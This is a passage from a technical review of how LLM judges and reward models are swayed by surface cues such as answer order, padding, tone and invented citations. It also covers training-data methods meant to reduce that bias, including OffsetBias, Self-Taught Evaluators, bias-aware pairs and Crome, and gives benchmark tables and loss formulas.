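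The table covers seven of the judges. The last two columns are calculated from the published results. The second-to-last column leaves out the three cues that do not apply to scalar models, which score each answer separately.

| Judge (year of release) | Accuracy without cues | BSR, all 12 cues | BSR, 9 shared cues | Net accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B (2024) | 66.1% | 42.4% | 51.8% | 20.0 |
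| Auto-J 13B (2023) | 65.6% | 38.5% | 46.7% | 21.0 |
| JudgeLM 7B (2023) | 53.4% | 31.6% | 33.7% | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, not trained to judge (2024) | 71.8% | 26.9% | 24.6% | 10.4 |
| Selene Mini 8B (2025) | 75.2% | 23.9% | 27.6% | 14.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, scalar (2025) | 83.0% | – | 11.4% | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 83.9% | 10.2% | 8.5% | 2.1 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that current fine-tuning practices may make generative judges rely more on superficial cues. The table is not enough to show this, because the judges also differ in starting model, training data and age. JudgeLM and Auto-J start from models released in 2023, so their high rates may reflect weak starting models rather than training by imitation. JudgeLM's rate is also hard to interpret because the judge was right on only 53.4% of the original pairs, so chance probably explains many of its changed verdicts.

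Zhou and colleagues tested both Selene Mini and its starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Selene has the lower BSR (23.9% against 31.6%), but the cues lower both models' accuracy by about 14 points. Selene's training seems to have made its verdicts steadier but no less susceptible to the cues overall. Its rank also depends on which cues are included. Selene has a lower BSR than Qwen2.5-7B across all 12 cues but a higher one across the 9 shared cues, because its advantage lies in ignoring order, claimed majorities and second thoughts.

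The same problem affects comparisons between scalar and generative judges. The rates for Skywork-Reward-V2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet seem close, at 11.4% and 10.2%, but Claude's rate is 8.5% on the same nine cues. Skywork changed 288 verdicts from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, a difference that is not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.056$).

Accuracy on ordinary data does not show how biased a judge is. Two scalar models built on Llama-3.1-8B were right on 83.1% and 83.0% of the original pairs, but their BSRs were 23.3% and 11.4%. Position can also inflate accuracy. In the original version of the order test, where the better answer always came first, Qwen2.5-7B was right 85.6% of the time, compared with at most 73.4% on the test sets for the nine shared cues.

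Cues can also move scores without changing which answer scores higher. In an earlier Skywork reward model, they shrank the average gap between the better and the worse answer from 8.23 to 5.76. Someone who uses the judge only to choose between answers may not notice, but a model trained on the scores receives a weaker reward for quality.

### Judges from 2026

All the judges in the survey date from 2025 or earlier. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) tested five newer general-purpose models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. It also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the original GPT-4o from May 2024, and eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed verdict and write no text. Most of these eight are language models fine-tuned for the purpose.

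The researchers sent each original prompt twice to measure how often a judge changes its verdict by chance. They define the excess as the share of verdicts that change with the cue minus the share that change when the original prompt is repeated. If 12% of verdicts change when a citation is added and 4% change on the repeat, the excess is 8 points. They count a judge as biased when the 95% confidence interval for its excess lies entirely above 5 points. The excess counts changes in both directions, so it isn't comparable with BSR.

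| Cue | Biased general-purpose judges of 2026 | Biased decision models |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 0 of 5 | 8 of 8 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 0 of 5 | 5 of 8 |
| Names of well-known models | 0 of 5 | 3 of 8 |
| Padding on the better answer | 5 of 5 | 3 of 8 |

The excess for order was 37 and 21 for the two older judges, but at most 6 for the five from 2026. Padding still changes verdicts, but the 2026 judges mark padded answers down, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured them.

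A judge that penalizes a cue looks robust when the cue is on the worse answer, as citations and padding are in JudgeBiasBench. Lukassen and colleagues therefore added invented citations to either the better or the worse answer. The median decision model was right 66% of the time without a citation, 81% when the worse answer had one, and 41% when the better answer did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's BSR of 3.1% for citations may likewise reflect penalizing citations rather than ignoring them, and the survey's results don't distinguish the two.

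Emotional tone had the largest effect on the decision models. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Tone affected the general-purpose judges of 2026 about as strongly as it had the older ones. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (late 2026) also found that tone and citations changed the most verdicts. On average, judges kept 72% of their verdicts after an emotional rewrite and 71% after an invented citation, against at least 82% for each of the other seven cues. Changed verdicts moved away from the emotional answer in 97% of cases and from the answer with the invented citation in 89%.

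Some of these changes may reflect sound judgment, since an invented source is a good reason to distrust an answer and an emotional rewrite can make an explanation less clear. Lukassen and colleagues found that some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict while others changed almost none, as one would expect if some had damaged the answer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) provides evidence that tone itself matters. Limiting its test to rewrites that had passed an audit moved the results by a few points at most.

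Most cues mainly changed close calls, as predicted. For these cues, 30% of verdicts to which the decision models gave a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone and citations on the better answer were exceptions and also reversed confident verdicts. Sending only a judge's uncertain verdicts to a second judge would therefore miss many of the mistakes caused by those two cues.

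Two of the decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, were fine-tuned from Qwen3.8-27B, so they can be compared with their starting model, which was mostly not possible in the 2026 survey of older judges. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance, while the two fine-tuned models changed 26 and 27. The difference could come from the fine-tuning or from the missing explanation, since Qwen wrote an explanation before its verdict and the decision models did not. The second possibility would fit the results from Con-J, where the version without rationales relied more on the planted cues.

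## Training pairs in which the worse answer looks better

If a judge follows a surface cue because the cue predicts its training labels, developers can add pairs in which the worse answer has the cue. With enough of these pairs, the cue no longer predicts the labels, and the judge can lower its loss only by learning what makes one answer better. In the most thorough experiments, such pairs roughly halved the rate at which cues overturned correct verdicts, and they had a larger effect than the choice of loss. The main risk is that the judge learns to penalize polished answers.

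### How many pairs it takes

Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 700 of 1,000 ordinary pairs. A developer then adds pairs in which the longer answer is worse.

| Added pairs | Longer answer carries the label | Log-odds of length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 0.85 |
| 400 | 700 of 1,400 (50%) | 0 |
| 1,000 | 700 of 2,000 (35%) | −0.62 |

With 400 added pairs, length does not predict which answer is labelled better. With 1,000, the shorter answer is labelled better more often, so a judge that fits the labels will favour shorter answers.

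Balancing a rare cue takes far fewer added pairs. Suppose that in 50 of the 1,000 ordinary pairs only one answer cites a source, and that people preferred the citing answer in 30 of them. Adding 10 pairs in which only the worse answer cites a source would balance the cue (30 of 60). Adding 100 instead would make a citation a strong sign of the worse answer (30 of 150, log-odds −1.39).

Early in training, each added pair also has more effect than an ordinary pair. If a biased judge gives the right verdict a probability of 10% on an added pair, SFT pushes that verdict up with strength 0.9, compared with 0.1 on an ordinary pair where the probability is already 90%.

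### One pair, step by step

JudgeBiasBench (Zhou et al.) gives an example from its training data. A user asks what 2 plus 2 is, "but spooky", and the preferred answer gives 4 in a spooky voice. The researchers pick a cue at random, in this case a confident tone. GPT-4o then writes a new answer that contains an error and displays the cue, saying that the sum is "undoubtedly 666". When GPT-4o compares the two answers, it still ranks the preferred one higher, so the pair goes into the training data with the new answer marked as worse.

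The last step is needed because adding polish can improve an answer. Another user writes "I want to argue with you", and the preferred answer agrees and asks for a topic. GPT-4o's well-formatted alternative was a useful guide to arguing well, which was better than the preferred answer. The researchers dropped this pair because it would have taught the judge to reject the better answer. The pair they kept is also debatable, since someone who asks for a spooky sum may want a joke, and 666 is arguably the better joke.

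### Answers to a different request

An easy way to get a well-written wrong answer is to take a good answer to a different request. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to build LLMBar, a benchmark on which many judges do worse than chance. In its Neighbor set, a weaker model answers the request and a stronger model answers a closely related one. The stronger model's answer tends to read better but does not do what the user asked.

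Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*, made training pairs this way without generating any new text. For a request $I$ from the JudgeLM dataset $D$, they looked for the most similar request that was still different enough:

$$I' = \operatorname*{argmax}_{I' \in D,\ \text{sim}(I,I') \le \epsilon} \text{sim}(I,I')$$

The similarity comes from a model that turns each request into a vector. Without the upper limit $\epsilon$, the search could return a paraphrase of $I$, whose answer would also be right for $I$. The existing answer to $I'$ serves as the worse answer to $I$. The researchers call the method "contrastive training", but only the data contain a contrast, because they fine-tuned Vicuna-7B by imitation on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary ones.

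| LLMBar set | Source of the worse answer | Ordinary pairs only | With added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Existing preference data | 71.5% | 69.0% |
| Neighbor | An answer to a similar existing request | 25.0% | 65.7% |
| GPTInst | An answer to a request altered by GPT-4 | 23.9% | 72.8% |
| GPTOut | GPT-4, asked for a bad answer | 48.9% | 39.4% |
| Manual | Written by hand | 29.3% | 39.1% |

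The two large gains are on the sets that use the same trick as the training pairs. GPTOut and Manual have fewer than 50 pairs each, so their changes of about 10 points could be due to chance.

The researchers also trained a classifier to predict verdicts from the answers without the request, and used it to select the most polished wrong answers. The average over the five sets fell from 54.8% to 47.1%. A likely reason is that the most polished wrong answer was often less closely related to the request, so the judge could reject it without reading carefully. Selecting wrong answers that resembled the right one worked better and produced the results in the table.

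*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2024) used a model to write the worse answers. Mixtral, an open model, answered each of 20,582 reasoning requests from real chat logs, then wrote an altered version of the request and a good answer to that version. The second answer is treated as the worse answer to the original request, so no person has to label the pairs. J1's chat pairs came from a similar procedure.

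Because one model writes both answers, style does not reveal which answer is worse. The worse answer looks about as good as the better one, which makes surface cues uninformative instead of misleading. Asking the model directly for a bad answer worked less well than altering the request, with RewardBench scores of 80.7 and 83.8 respectively after one round of training.

The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, learned by imitation. For each pair, the researchers sampled 15 judgments, kept one with the right verdict and fine-tuned the model on it, computing the loss only on the judgment. They repeated this for five rounds, starting each time from the original model but using the latest judge to write the judgments. For comparison, they ran four rounds on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human preference labels.

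| RewardBench category | Untrained | Altered requests, 5 rounds | Human labels, 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.6 | 96.6 | 94.1 |
| Chat Hard | 58.9 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| Safety | 69.2 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| Reasoning | 78.5 | 81.0 | 85.1 |
| Overall | 75.4 | 88.3 | 87.0 |

The biggest advantage over human labels is in Chat Hard, which takes most of its pairs from LLMBar. On MT-Bench, where people compared real models' answers, agreement rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. In a single round, pairs based on reasoning requests raised the Chat Hard score to 70.6, while pairs based on coding requests left it at 55.9, no better than before training.

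### Polished answers with planted errors

*OffsetBias* trained on both off-topic answers and answers with deliberate errors. For the 3,062 off-topic pairs, GPT-4 altered the request and answered the altered version. The better answer came from GPT-3.5 or an existing dataset, so a stronger model usually wrote the worse answer. For the other 5,442 pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus answered the original request but introduced one of five kinds of error, such as a false fact or a missing part. One of these answers fluently describes the kookaburra as a bird native to Korea.

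*OffsetBias* first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers with a particular bias, but the right level of difficulty was hard to get. The paper instead asked for answers with errors and relied on GPT-4's usual polish to make them look good.

They also discarded any pair that two existing judges both got right. This keeps the training data hard, but it can raise the share of wrong labels. Suppose 5% of the generated pairs are mislabelled, and both judges agree with the label on 60% of the correctly labelled pairs but only 10% of the mislabelled ones. After filtering, about 11% of the pairs are mislabelled.

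The researchers trained the judge by imitation on ordinary data, with and without the new pairs, and then left out each kind of pair in turn. The table gives accuracy on LLMBar, MT-Bench and HHH, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The first row is calculated from the published results for each subset.

| Training data | LLMBar | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 69.1% | 84.6% | 76.2% |
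| Plus planted errors | 67.2% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| Plus off-topic answers | 77.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |
| Plus both | 81.4% | 88.7% | 80.5% |

Training on off-topic answers helps on LLMBar, where most of the wrong answers are off-topic, but hardly helps elsewhere. Training on planted errors helps on the other two tests, but on its own it doesn't improve results on LLMBar. The judge therefore seems to have learned to detect the particular faults in its training pairs rather than to discount polish in general.

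The small share of new pairs supports the same conclusion. They made up only about 3% of the training data, too few to change how well a common cue such as length predicts the labels overall. They could still teach the judge to check whether an answer addresses the request, if the ordinary pairs rarely required this.

*OffsetBias* also trained a scalar reward model, this time with a loss that compares the scores of the two answers, and averaged its weights with those of an existing reward model, FsfairX. The merged model scored 80.7 on Chat Hard, up from 65.1 for FsfairX, and 97.2 on Chat, down from 99.4.

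### Answers written to show a named bias

JudgeBiasBench creates more targeted training pairs by telling GPT-4o to make an error and display a specific cue at the same time. It uses this method for nine of the twelve cues. For the other three, it changes the prompt and leaves the answers unchanged. The base data come from a collection of 65,000 preference pairs.

A further check by GPT-4o removed 11.9% of the pairs. Zhou and colleagues repeated this check with a Qwen model to see whether GPT-4o was too lenient with its own writing. The two models agreed on 83.7% of the pairs, which they take as reassuring. But this is weak evidence that both models recognise the same faulty pairs, because two checkers that each accepted 88.1% of the pairs at random would agree 79% of the time ($0.881^2 + 0.119^2$). A check by two doctoral students is more convincing. Of 100 pairs that had passed, 96 had the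 better answer marked correctly, though only 87 clearly showed the intended cue.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes how to choose the cues for each judge. A model first explains which biases a given reward model shows. The rejected answer is then minimally rewritten to trigger one of those biases, while the preferred answer stays unchanged. The reward model is trained on the resulting pairs with the usual pairwise loss.

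| Construction | How the worse answer looks | Training of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Similar request from the same dataset (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) | Varies | Imitation |
| Altered request, same writer (*Self-Taught Evaluators*) | About as good | Imitation of its own correct judgments |
| Altered request or planted error (*OffsetBias*) | Usually better | Imitation; contrast of scores for the scalar model |
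| Planted error with a named cue (JudgeBiasBench) | Better in a chosen way | Brief imitation, then GRPO; contrast of scores for the scalar model |

### Scalar judges: the data matter more than the loss

The JudgeBiasBench experiments are the most informative because they vary the data and the loss separately. For scalar judges, the researchers compared two losses. Write $s^+$ for the score of the preferred answer and $s^-$ for that of the rejected one. The hinge loss is

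$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \max\big(0,\ 1 - (s^+ - s^-)\big)$$

It falls to zero once the preferred answer leads by a margin of 1. InfoNCE compares the preferred answer with several rejected ones at once. If $\tilde{s}_1, \dots, \tilde{s}_n$ are the scores of the added answers, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{s^-/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\tilde{s}_i/\tau}}$$

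The constant $\tau$, set to 0.5 here, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest-scoring rejected answers. Suppose a judge scores the correct answer to the decimals question 1, a plain wrong answer 0 and a polished wrong answer 2. The loss is 2.14, and the polished answer receives 98% of the downward push on the rejected answers' scores. The hinge loss acts similarly here because the correct answer already leads the plain wrong answer by the full margin, so only the polished one adds to the loss.

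Without added answers, InfoNCE reduces to $-\log\sigma\big((s^+ - s^-)/\tau\big)$, which is the Bradley-Terry loss with rescaled scores. Both losses are therefore pairwise on ordinary data, so a comparison of the two tests the effect of comparing several answers at once only when answers are added.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each combination. BSR is the share of originally correct verdicts that the cues overturn.

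| Loss | Added pairs | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues | BSR | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | None | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% | 60.9% | 69.8% |
| Hinge | *OffsetBias* | 77.4% | 60.9% | 29.6% | 61.4% | 69.6% |
| Hinge | Bias-aware | 75.9% | 77.7% | 14.4% | 63.1% | 71.2% |
| InfoNCE | None | 74.3% | 58.4% | 30.4% | 62.3% | 67.5% |
| InfoNCE | Bias-aware | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 58.3% | 71.3% |

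The bias-aware data lowered BSR by 18.9 points with the hinge loss and by 18.2 with InfoNCE. Switching from hinge to InfoNCE lowered BSR by only 2.9 points on ordinary data and 2.2 on bias-aware data. A scalar judge can therefore learn to resist these cues with either loss, as long as the data contain the right counterexamples.

Training on the *OffsetBias* pairs with the same hinge loss lowered BSR by 3.7 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the dataset's lack of specific cues. Quantity may also matter, since *OffsetBias* has 8,504 pairs, while the bias-aware data add one new rejected answer to every ordinary pair.

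Scores on JudgeBench, a test of hard reasoning, fell by 4 points when the researchers added bias-aware data under InfoNCE but rose by 2 under the hinge loss. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so changes of this size could be due to chance. Still, a judge built on Llama-3.1-8B with InfoNCE and bias-aware data also scored 4 points lower on JudgeBench than one trained with the hinge loss on ordinary data.

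### Generative judges: what the ablation leaves open

For generative judges, the researchers started with SFT on reasoning written by GPT-4o and continued with GRPO. These judges also began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Training | Added pairs | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues | BSR | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 37.1% | 45.8% |
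| SFT only | Bias-aware | 72.8% | 60.8% | 26.4% | 41.4% | 49.9% |
| GRPO only | Bias-aware | 71.7% | 76.5% | 12.7% | 49.1% | 58.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO | None | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 53.4% | 61.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | Bias-aware | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| SFT | *OffsetBias* | 74.8% | 66.9% | 20.5% | 51.4% | 62.9% |

The two rows for SFT followed by GRPO isolate the effect of the data. Training on ordinary pairs lowered BSR by 6.2 points, and adding bias-aware pairs lowered it by another 9.9.

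The experiment has no judge trained by SFT on all the bias-aware data, so it does not show how much GRPO adds to imitation when both use the same pairs. The gap between SFT alone (26.4%) and GRPO alone (12.7%) could reflect the small size of the SFT stage rather than an inability of imitation to use these pairs. That stage made a single pass over 100 examples per cue, about 1,200 in all. With the listed batch size on eight processors, that makes roughly 19 updates at a low learning rate. The *OffsetBias* judge, which learned by SFT from a full preference dataset, gained 14 points on JudgeBench, compared with 4 for the small SFT stage.

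The *OffsetBias* row is no substitute, because it differs from the full recipe in both data and loss and has no matching SFT judge trained on ordinary pairs alone. Its BSR of 20.5% is almost the same as that of the GRPO judge trained without added pairs, so the *OffsetBias* data may have contributed little here.

It is also unclear whether the SFT stage helped. The full recipe's BSR is 1.9 points lower than that of GRPO alone. But when the researchers replaced GPT-4o's reasoning with Gemini 2.0 Flash's, BSR after GRPO was 14.1%, and when they used bare verdicts it was 14.3%, both worse than without SFT. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a teacher's reasoning consistently helps, but Gemini's lowered BSR by only 0.2 points compared with bare verdicts.

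The full recipe uses one bias-aware pair for every four ordinary ones. The researchers also tried higher proportions, and those runs suggest how much BSR can vary between similar judges.

| Bias-aware to ordinary pairs | BSR | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 20.7% | 80.4% | 53.4% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| 1 to 4 | 10.8% | 79.7% | 49.7% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| 2 to 4 | 15.1% | 75.0% | 48.3% | 59.7% | 59.5% |
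| 3 to 4 | 11.1% | 72.3% | 51.7% | 57.3% | 58.2% |
| 4 to 4 | 11.9% | 75.2% | 48.0% | 53.2% | 56.5% |

BSR rises from 10.8% to 15.1% and then falls to 11.1% as the proportion increases, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the data. Differences of a few points between recipes therefore mean little, though the drop from 20.7% is too large to explain this way. The losses on other benchmarks show a clearer trend. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the judge loses 8 points on RMB, another preference benchmark, and 5 each on RewardBench, JudgeBench and RM-Bench. A small share of bias-aware pairs brings nearly all the benefit with much smaller losses.

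### Cues left by the writer of the wrong answers

If one model writes all the wrong answers, its style becomes a new surface cue. GPT-4o wrote every rewritten answer in the bias-aware data, and GPT-4 wrote most of the wrong answers in *OffsetBias*. A judge could lower its loss on these pairs by recognising the writer. *OffsetBias* acknowledges this and suggests that learning to reject GPT-4's style may be part of why its data work, since ordinary preference data favour that style.

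The test results give this explanation little support. If the *OffsetBias* judge had mainly learned to reject GPT-4's writing, its accuracy should have improved on GPTOut, where GPT-4 wrote the bad answers, but it rose only from 59.6% to 60.6%. The judge should also have done worse on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 is one of the six models compared, but its agreement with people rose from 73.7% to 77.9%. In JudgeBiasBench's tests of length, tone and other style cues, Gemini rewrote both answers, so recognising GPT-4o's writing would not help a judge.

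Developers can avoid the problem by having one model write both answers, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. With a single model, it is harder to make the wrong answer clearly more polished, unless the model gets different style instructions for each answer.

### Tests that resemble the training pairs

The bias-aware judges trained on the same twelve cues that JudgeBiasBench tests. For claimed majorities, second thoughts and answer order, the researchers used the same manipulations for training and testing. In the second-thoughts test, the better answer always comes first and a fixed phrase separates the two answers. A judge trained on such pairs could learn to pick the first answer whenever the phrase appears. Training on some of the cues and testing on the others would show whether the resistance generalizes to cues the judges haven't trained on, but the published experiments don't include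 this test.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a more independent check. GPT-4o wrote most of its right and wrong answers, and each answer has a short, a detailed and a formatted version. The right answer has the richer style in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the wrong answer has the richer style in Hard pairs. The results include FsfairX and the version of it trained on *OffsetBias*.

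| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| FsfairX with *OffsetBias* | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% |

The model improved by 7 points on the Hard pairs, less than half its 16-point gain on Chat Hard. Accuracy on the Normal pairs barely changed, so the training weakened the model's preference for style without making it much better at finding errors. The bias-aware data changed overall RM-Bench scores even less. They rose 1.4 points with the hinge loss and 3.8 with InfoNCE, and fell 2.5 for the generative judge.

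### Ignoring polish and distrusting it

Most of the benchmark's cues are on the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes cues can get as low a BSR as one that ignores them. Accuracy helps to tell the two apart, because adding cues to the worse answers should leave the accuracy of a judge that ignores them about the same. But the bias-aware judges became more accurate when the cues were added, from 72.1% to 77.4% for the generative judge and from 75.5% to 80.5% for the scalar one.

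The published accuracies and BSRs also show roughly how many wrong verdicts became right once the worse answer gained a cue.

| Judge | Without bias-aware pairs | With bias-aware pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Generative (SFT, then GRPO) | 26% | 47% |
| Scalar (InfoNCE) | 26% | 58% |

The scalar judge corrected more than half of its original mistakes when the wrong answer became longer, more confident or better formatted. Part of the improvement may come from the benchmark's filter, which may have left easier pairs. But judges trained without bias-aware data corrected far fewer mistakes on the same pairs. Most likely, the bias-aware judges count these cues against an answer to some extent.

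This result is predictable because the scalar judge was trained on one cue-laden wrong answer for every ordinary one. That ratio is more than enough to teach it to treat many cues, especially rare ones, as signs of a bad answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports the same kind of reversal for length, where efforts to reduce length bias can leave reward models that prefer short wrong answers to correct ones.

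A judge can lose accuracy on pairs where the better answer is more polished without having learned to count polish against an answer. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reweighted a reward model's existing training pairs to reduce its reliance on style. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where the worse answer is more polished, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the Easy pairs, where the better answer is. The model was getting less help from style on the Easy pairs, but it still did better on them than on the Hard ones, so it still favoured polish. A model that counted polish against an answer would do better on the Hard pairs. SOLAR-10.7B, a general-purpose model in the original RM-Bench results, fits this pattern, with 57.5% on Easy pairs and 69.4% on Hard ones.

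Training a judge to ignore style completely may not be the right goal either. Zhou and colleagues (2024) note that people value detail, fluency and good presentation, so a judge that ignores these qualities would match human preferences less well. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore measure a trained model's preference for a cue against people's preference rather than against zero.

Putting a cue on the better answer would directly test whether a judge has learned to penalize answers that contain it. JudgeBiasBench already does this for remarks about the writer's gender or race, while the bias-aware training data put such remarks on the worse answer. A judge that had learned to penalize these remarks would do badly on the gender and race tests. The published results for the trained judges combine all the cues into one score, so this failure would be easy to miss.

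## Training pairs that change one feature at a time

Pairs in which the worse answer looks better can teach a judge to penalize polish, because the more polished answer is always the worse one. Developers can avoid this by changing only one feature of an answer, then labelling the result according to whether the change affects quality. In the largest test of this idea, judges trained this way were 8 to 13 points more accurate on reworded answers than judges trained on ordinary pairs. But language models make the edits, and they often change more than one feature.

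### Quality edits and surface edits

The correct answer to the decimals question is "0.9 is larger." A quality edit changes only the deciding feature, giving "0.11 is larger," which the developer labels worse. A surface edit puts the heading "Analysis summary" above "0.9 is larger." The claim is the same, so the developer labels the two versions a tie.

Suppose a scalar judge gives $c$ points for a correct answer and $h$ points for a heading.

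| Pair | Gap in scores | What lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Quality edit: the original beats "0.11 is larger" | $c$ | A larger $c$ |
| Surface edit: the original ties with the version under a heading | $-h$ | An $h$ closer to 0 |
| Misleading negative: the original beats "0.11 is larger" under a heading | $c-h$ | A larger $c$ or a smaller $h$, even below 0 |

The quality edit teaches the judge to value correctness but has no effect on $h$, so a preference for headings that came from other data survives. The surface edit removes that preference. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the scores of two tied answers, the usual loss is

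$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The loss on a pair labeled a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 whether the heading adds two points or subtracts two. Training on ties therefore discourages both a preference for headings and a penalty for them, whereas misleading negatives push the judge's scores in only one direction.

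A judge that must pick a winner can still learn from surface edits, even though it can't call a tie. The developer takes an ordinary comparison, adds a heading to one answer, and keeps the original verdict as the label. The heading has to go on the better answer as often as on the worse one, or the pairs become misleading negatives again.

### How Crome builds its pairs

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues combined quality edits with ties in a method called Crome (*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, 2025). They started from UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 answer pairs, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to name the deciding features and write the edits.

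For each pair, Gemini reads the question and both answers, then names five "mutually exclusive" attributes relevant to the question, with weights that add up to 1. For example, for a request for a table of two causes of global warming, Gemini lists accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). It then lists five things that would raise or lower each attribute, such as a correct account of how greenhouse gases trap heat.

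Gemini next makes the better answer worse and the worse answer better, one attribute at a time, with instructions to keep everything else the same. In one edit meant to reduce accuracy, it wrote that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter". A further prompt checks whether only the intended attribute changed. Each original pair yields up to ten edited pairs.

To make ties, Srivastava and colleagues pair an unrelated question with two existing answers, which may be an original and its edited version. For example, "0.9 is larger" and "0.11 is larger" are equally useless as answers to a question about the capital of France, so the pair is a tie. If the judge prefers one of them, the preference must come from something other than relevance.

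Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the judge could learn to reward length along with clarity. Tied pairs are meant to correct this. They put the same two answers under an unrelated question and label them a tie, which trains the judge to ignore the difference in length. Reusing the answers also avoids new text that could accidentally change their quality.

However, a judge can satisfy these labels by learning to score all irrelevant answers equally, while still favouring bullet points in relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues come close to describing this outcome when they explain that the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only in relevant answers.

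The researchers then train a first judge on the original pairs alone and keep only the new pairs on which its probability misses the target by more than 0.2. For a tie, this means that the judge favoured one answer with a probability above 70%. The final dataset is about 3.5 times the size of the original. The training loss adds the tie loss to the usual loss on better and worse answers, with equal weight. (The published formula has the wrong sign on the tie term, which would reward unequal scores.)

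### What Crome improves

The researchers compared Crome with training on the original pairs and with RRM, an earlier method that adds a similar amount of data by combining answers with answers to other questions. They trained a scalar judge and a pairwise judge, which reads both answers and outputs a letter. The table gives accuracy for judges built on Gemma-2-9B. UltraFeedback is the held-out part of the training set. Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning are parts of RewardBench. reWordBench alters RewardBench's texts in ways that should not change the verdict, such as adding a random Twitter handle or putting spaces around punctuation.

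| Judge | Training data | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Original | 74.6 | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 60.0 |
| Pairwise | RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Pairwise | Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 72.7 |
| Scalar | Original | 74.6 | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 | 61.5 |
| Scalar | RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 | 65.7 |
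| Scalar | Crome | 74.0 | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 | 69.8 |

Crome makes the judges slightly worse at predicting labels like those in the training set and clearly better elsewhere. One would expect this if the original judges had relied on cues that happen to predict UltraFeedback's labels. Across three training runs, the RewardBench averages had standard deviations of at most 0.7 points, so the gains are unlikely to be noise. The 72.7 for the pairwise judge is less certain, because the paper also gives a relative drop from RewardBench that implies about 70.5.

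Crome's largest gains over RRM are in safety. On Chat Hard, where the worse answer is often a polished answer to a different question, Crome scores only a point higher than RRM with the pairwise judge and 3 points lower with the scalar one. When the judges start from Qwen2.5-7B, Crome scores lower than RRM on Chat Hard in both formats. RRM trains on answers to other questions, so these results fit the pattern in *OffsetBias*, where judges mainly learned to detect the faults in their training pairs.

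The researchers also used the judges to pick the best of several answers to each request. When the judges chose from 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%. On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests, the answers Crome chose complied with 39.4% of the harmful requests, compared with 41.7% for RRM. Crome's rate was lower, at 32.2%, when it had only two answers to choose from, so it still rewards something that harmful answers have.

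In the ablations, every version with ties did better than quality edits alone, which supports the argument that quality edits leave old preferences in place. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench average. The best method for reWordBench was to rewrite the worse answer to match the better one's content, keep its own style, and label the rewrite and the better answer a tie. These ties keep the original question, so the judge cannot get them right just by recognising irrelevant answers. No version used ties without quality edits, so the ablations don't show how much ties would achieve alone.

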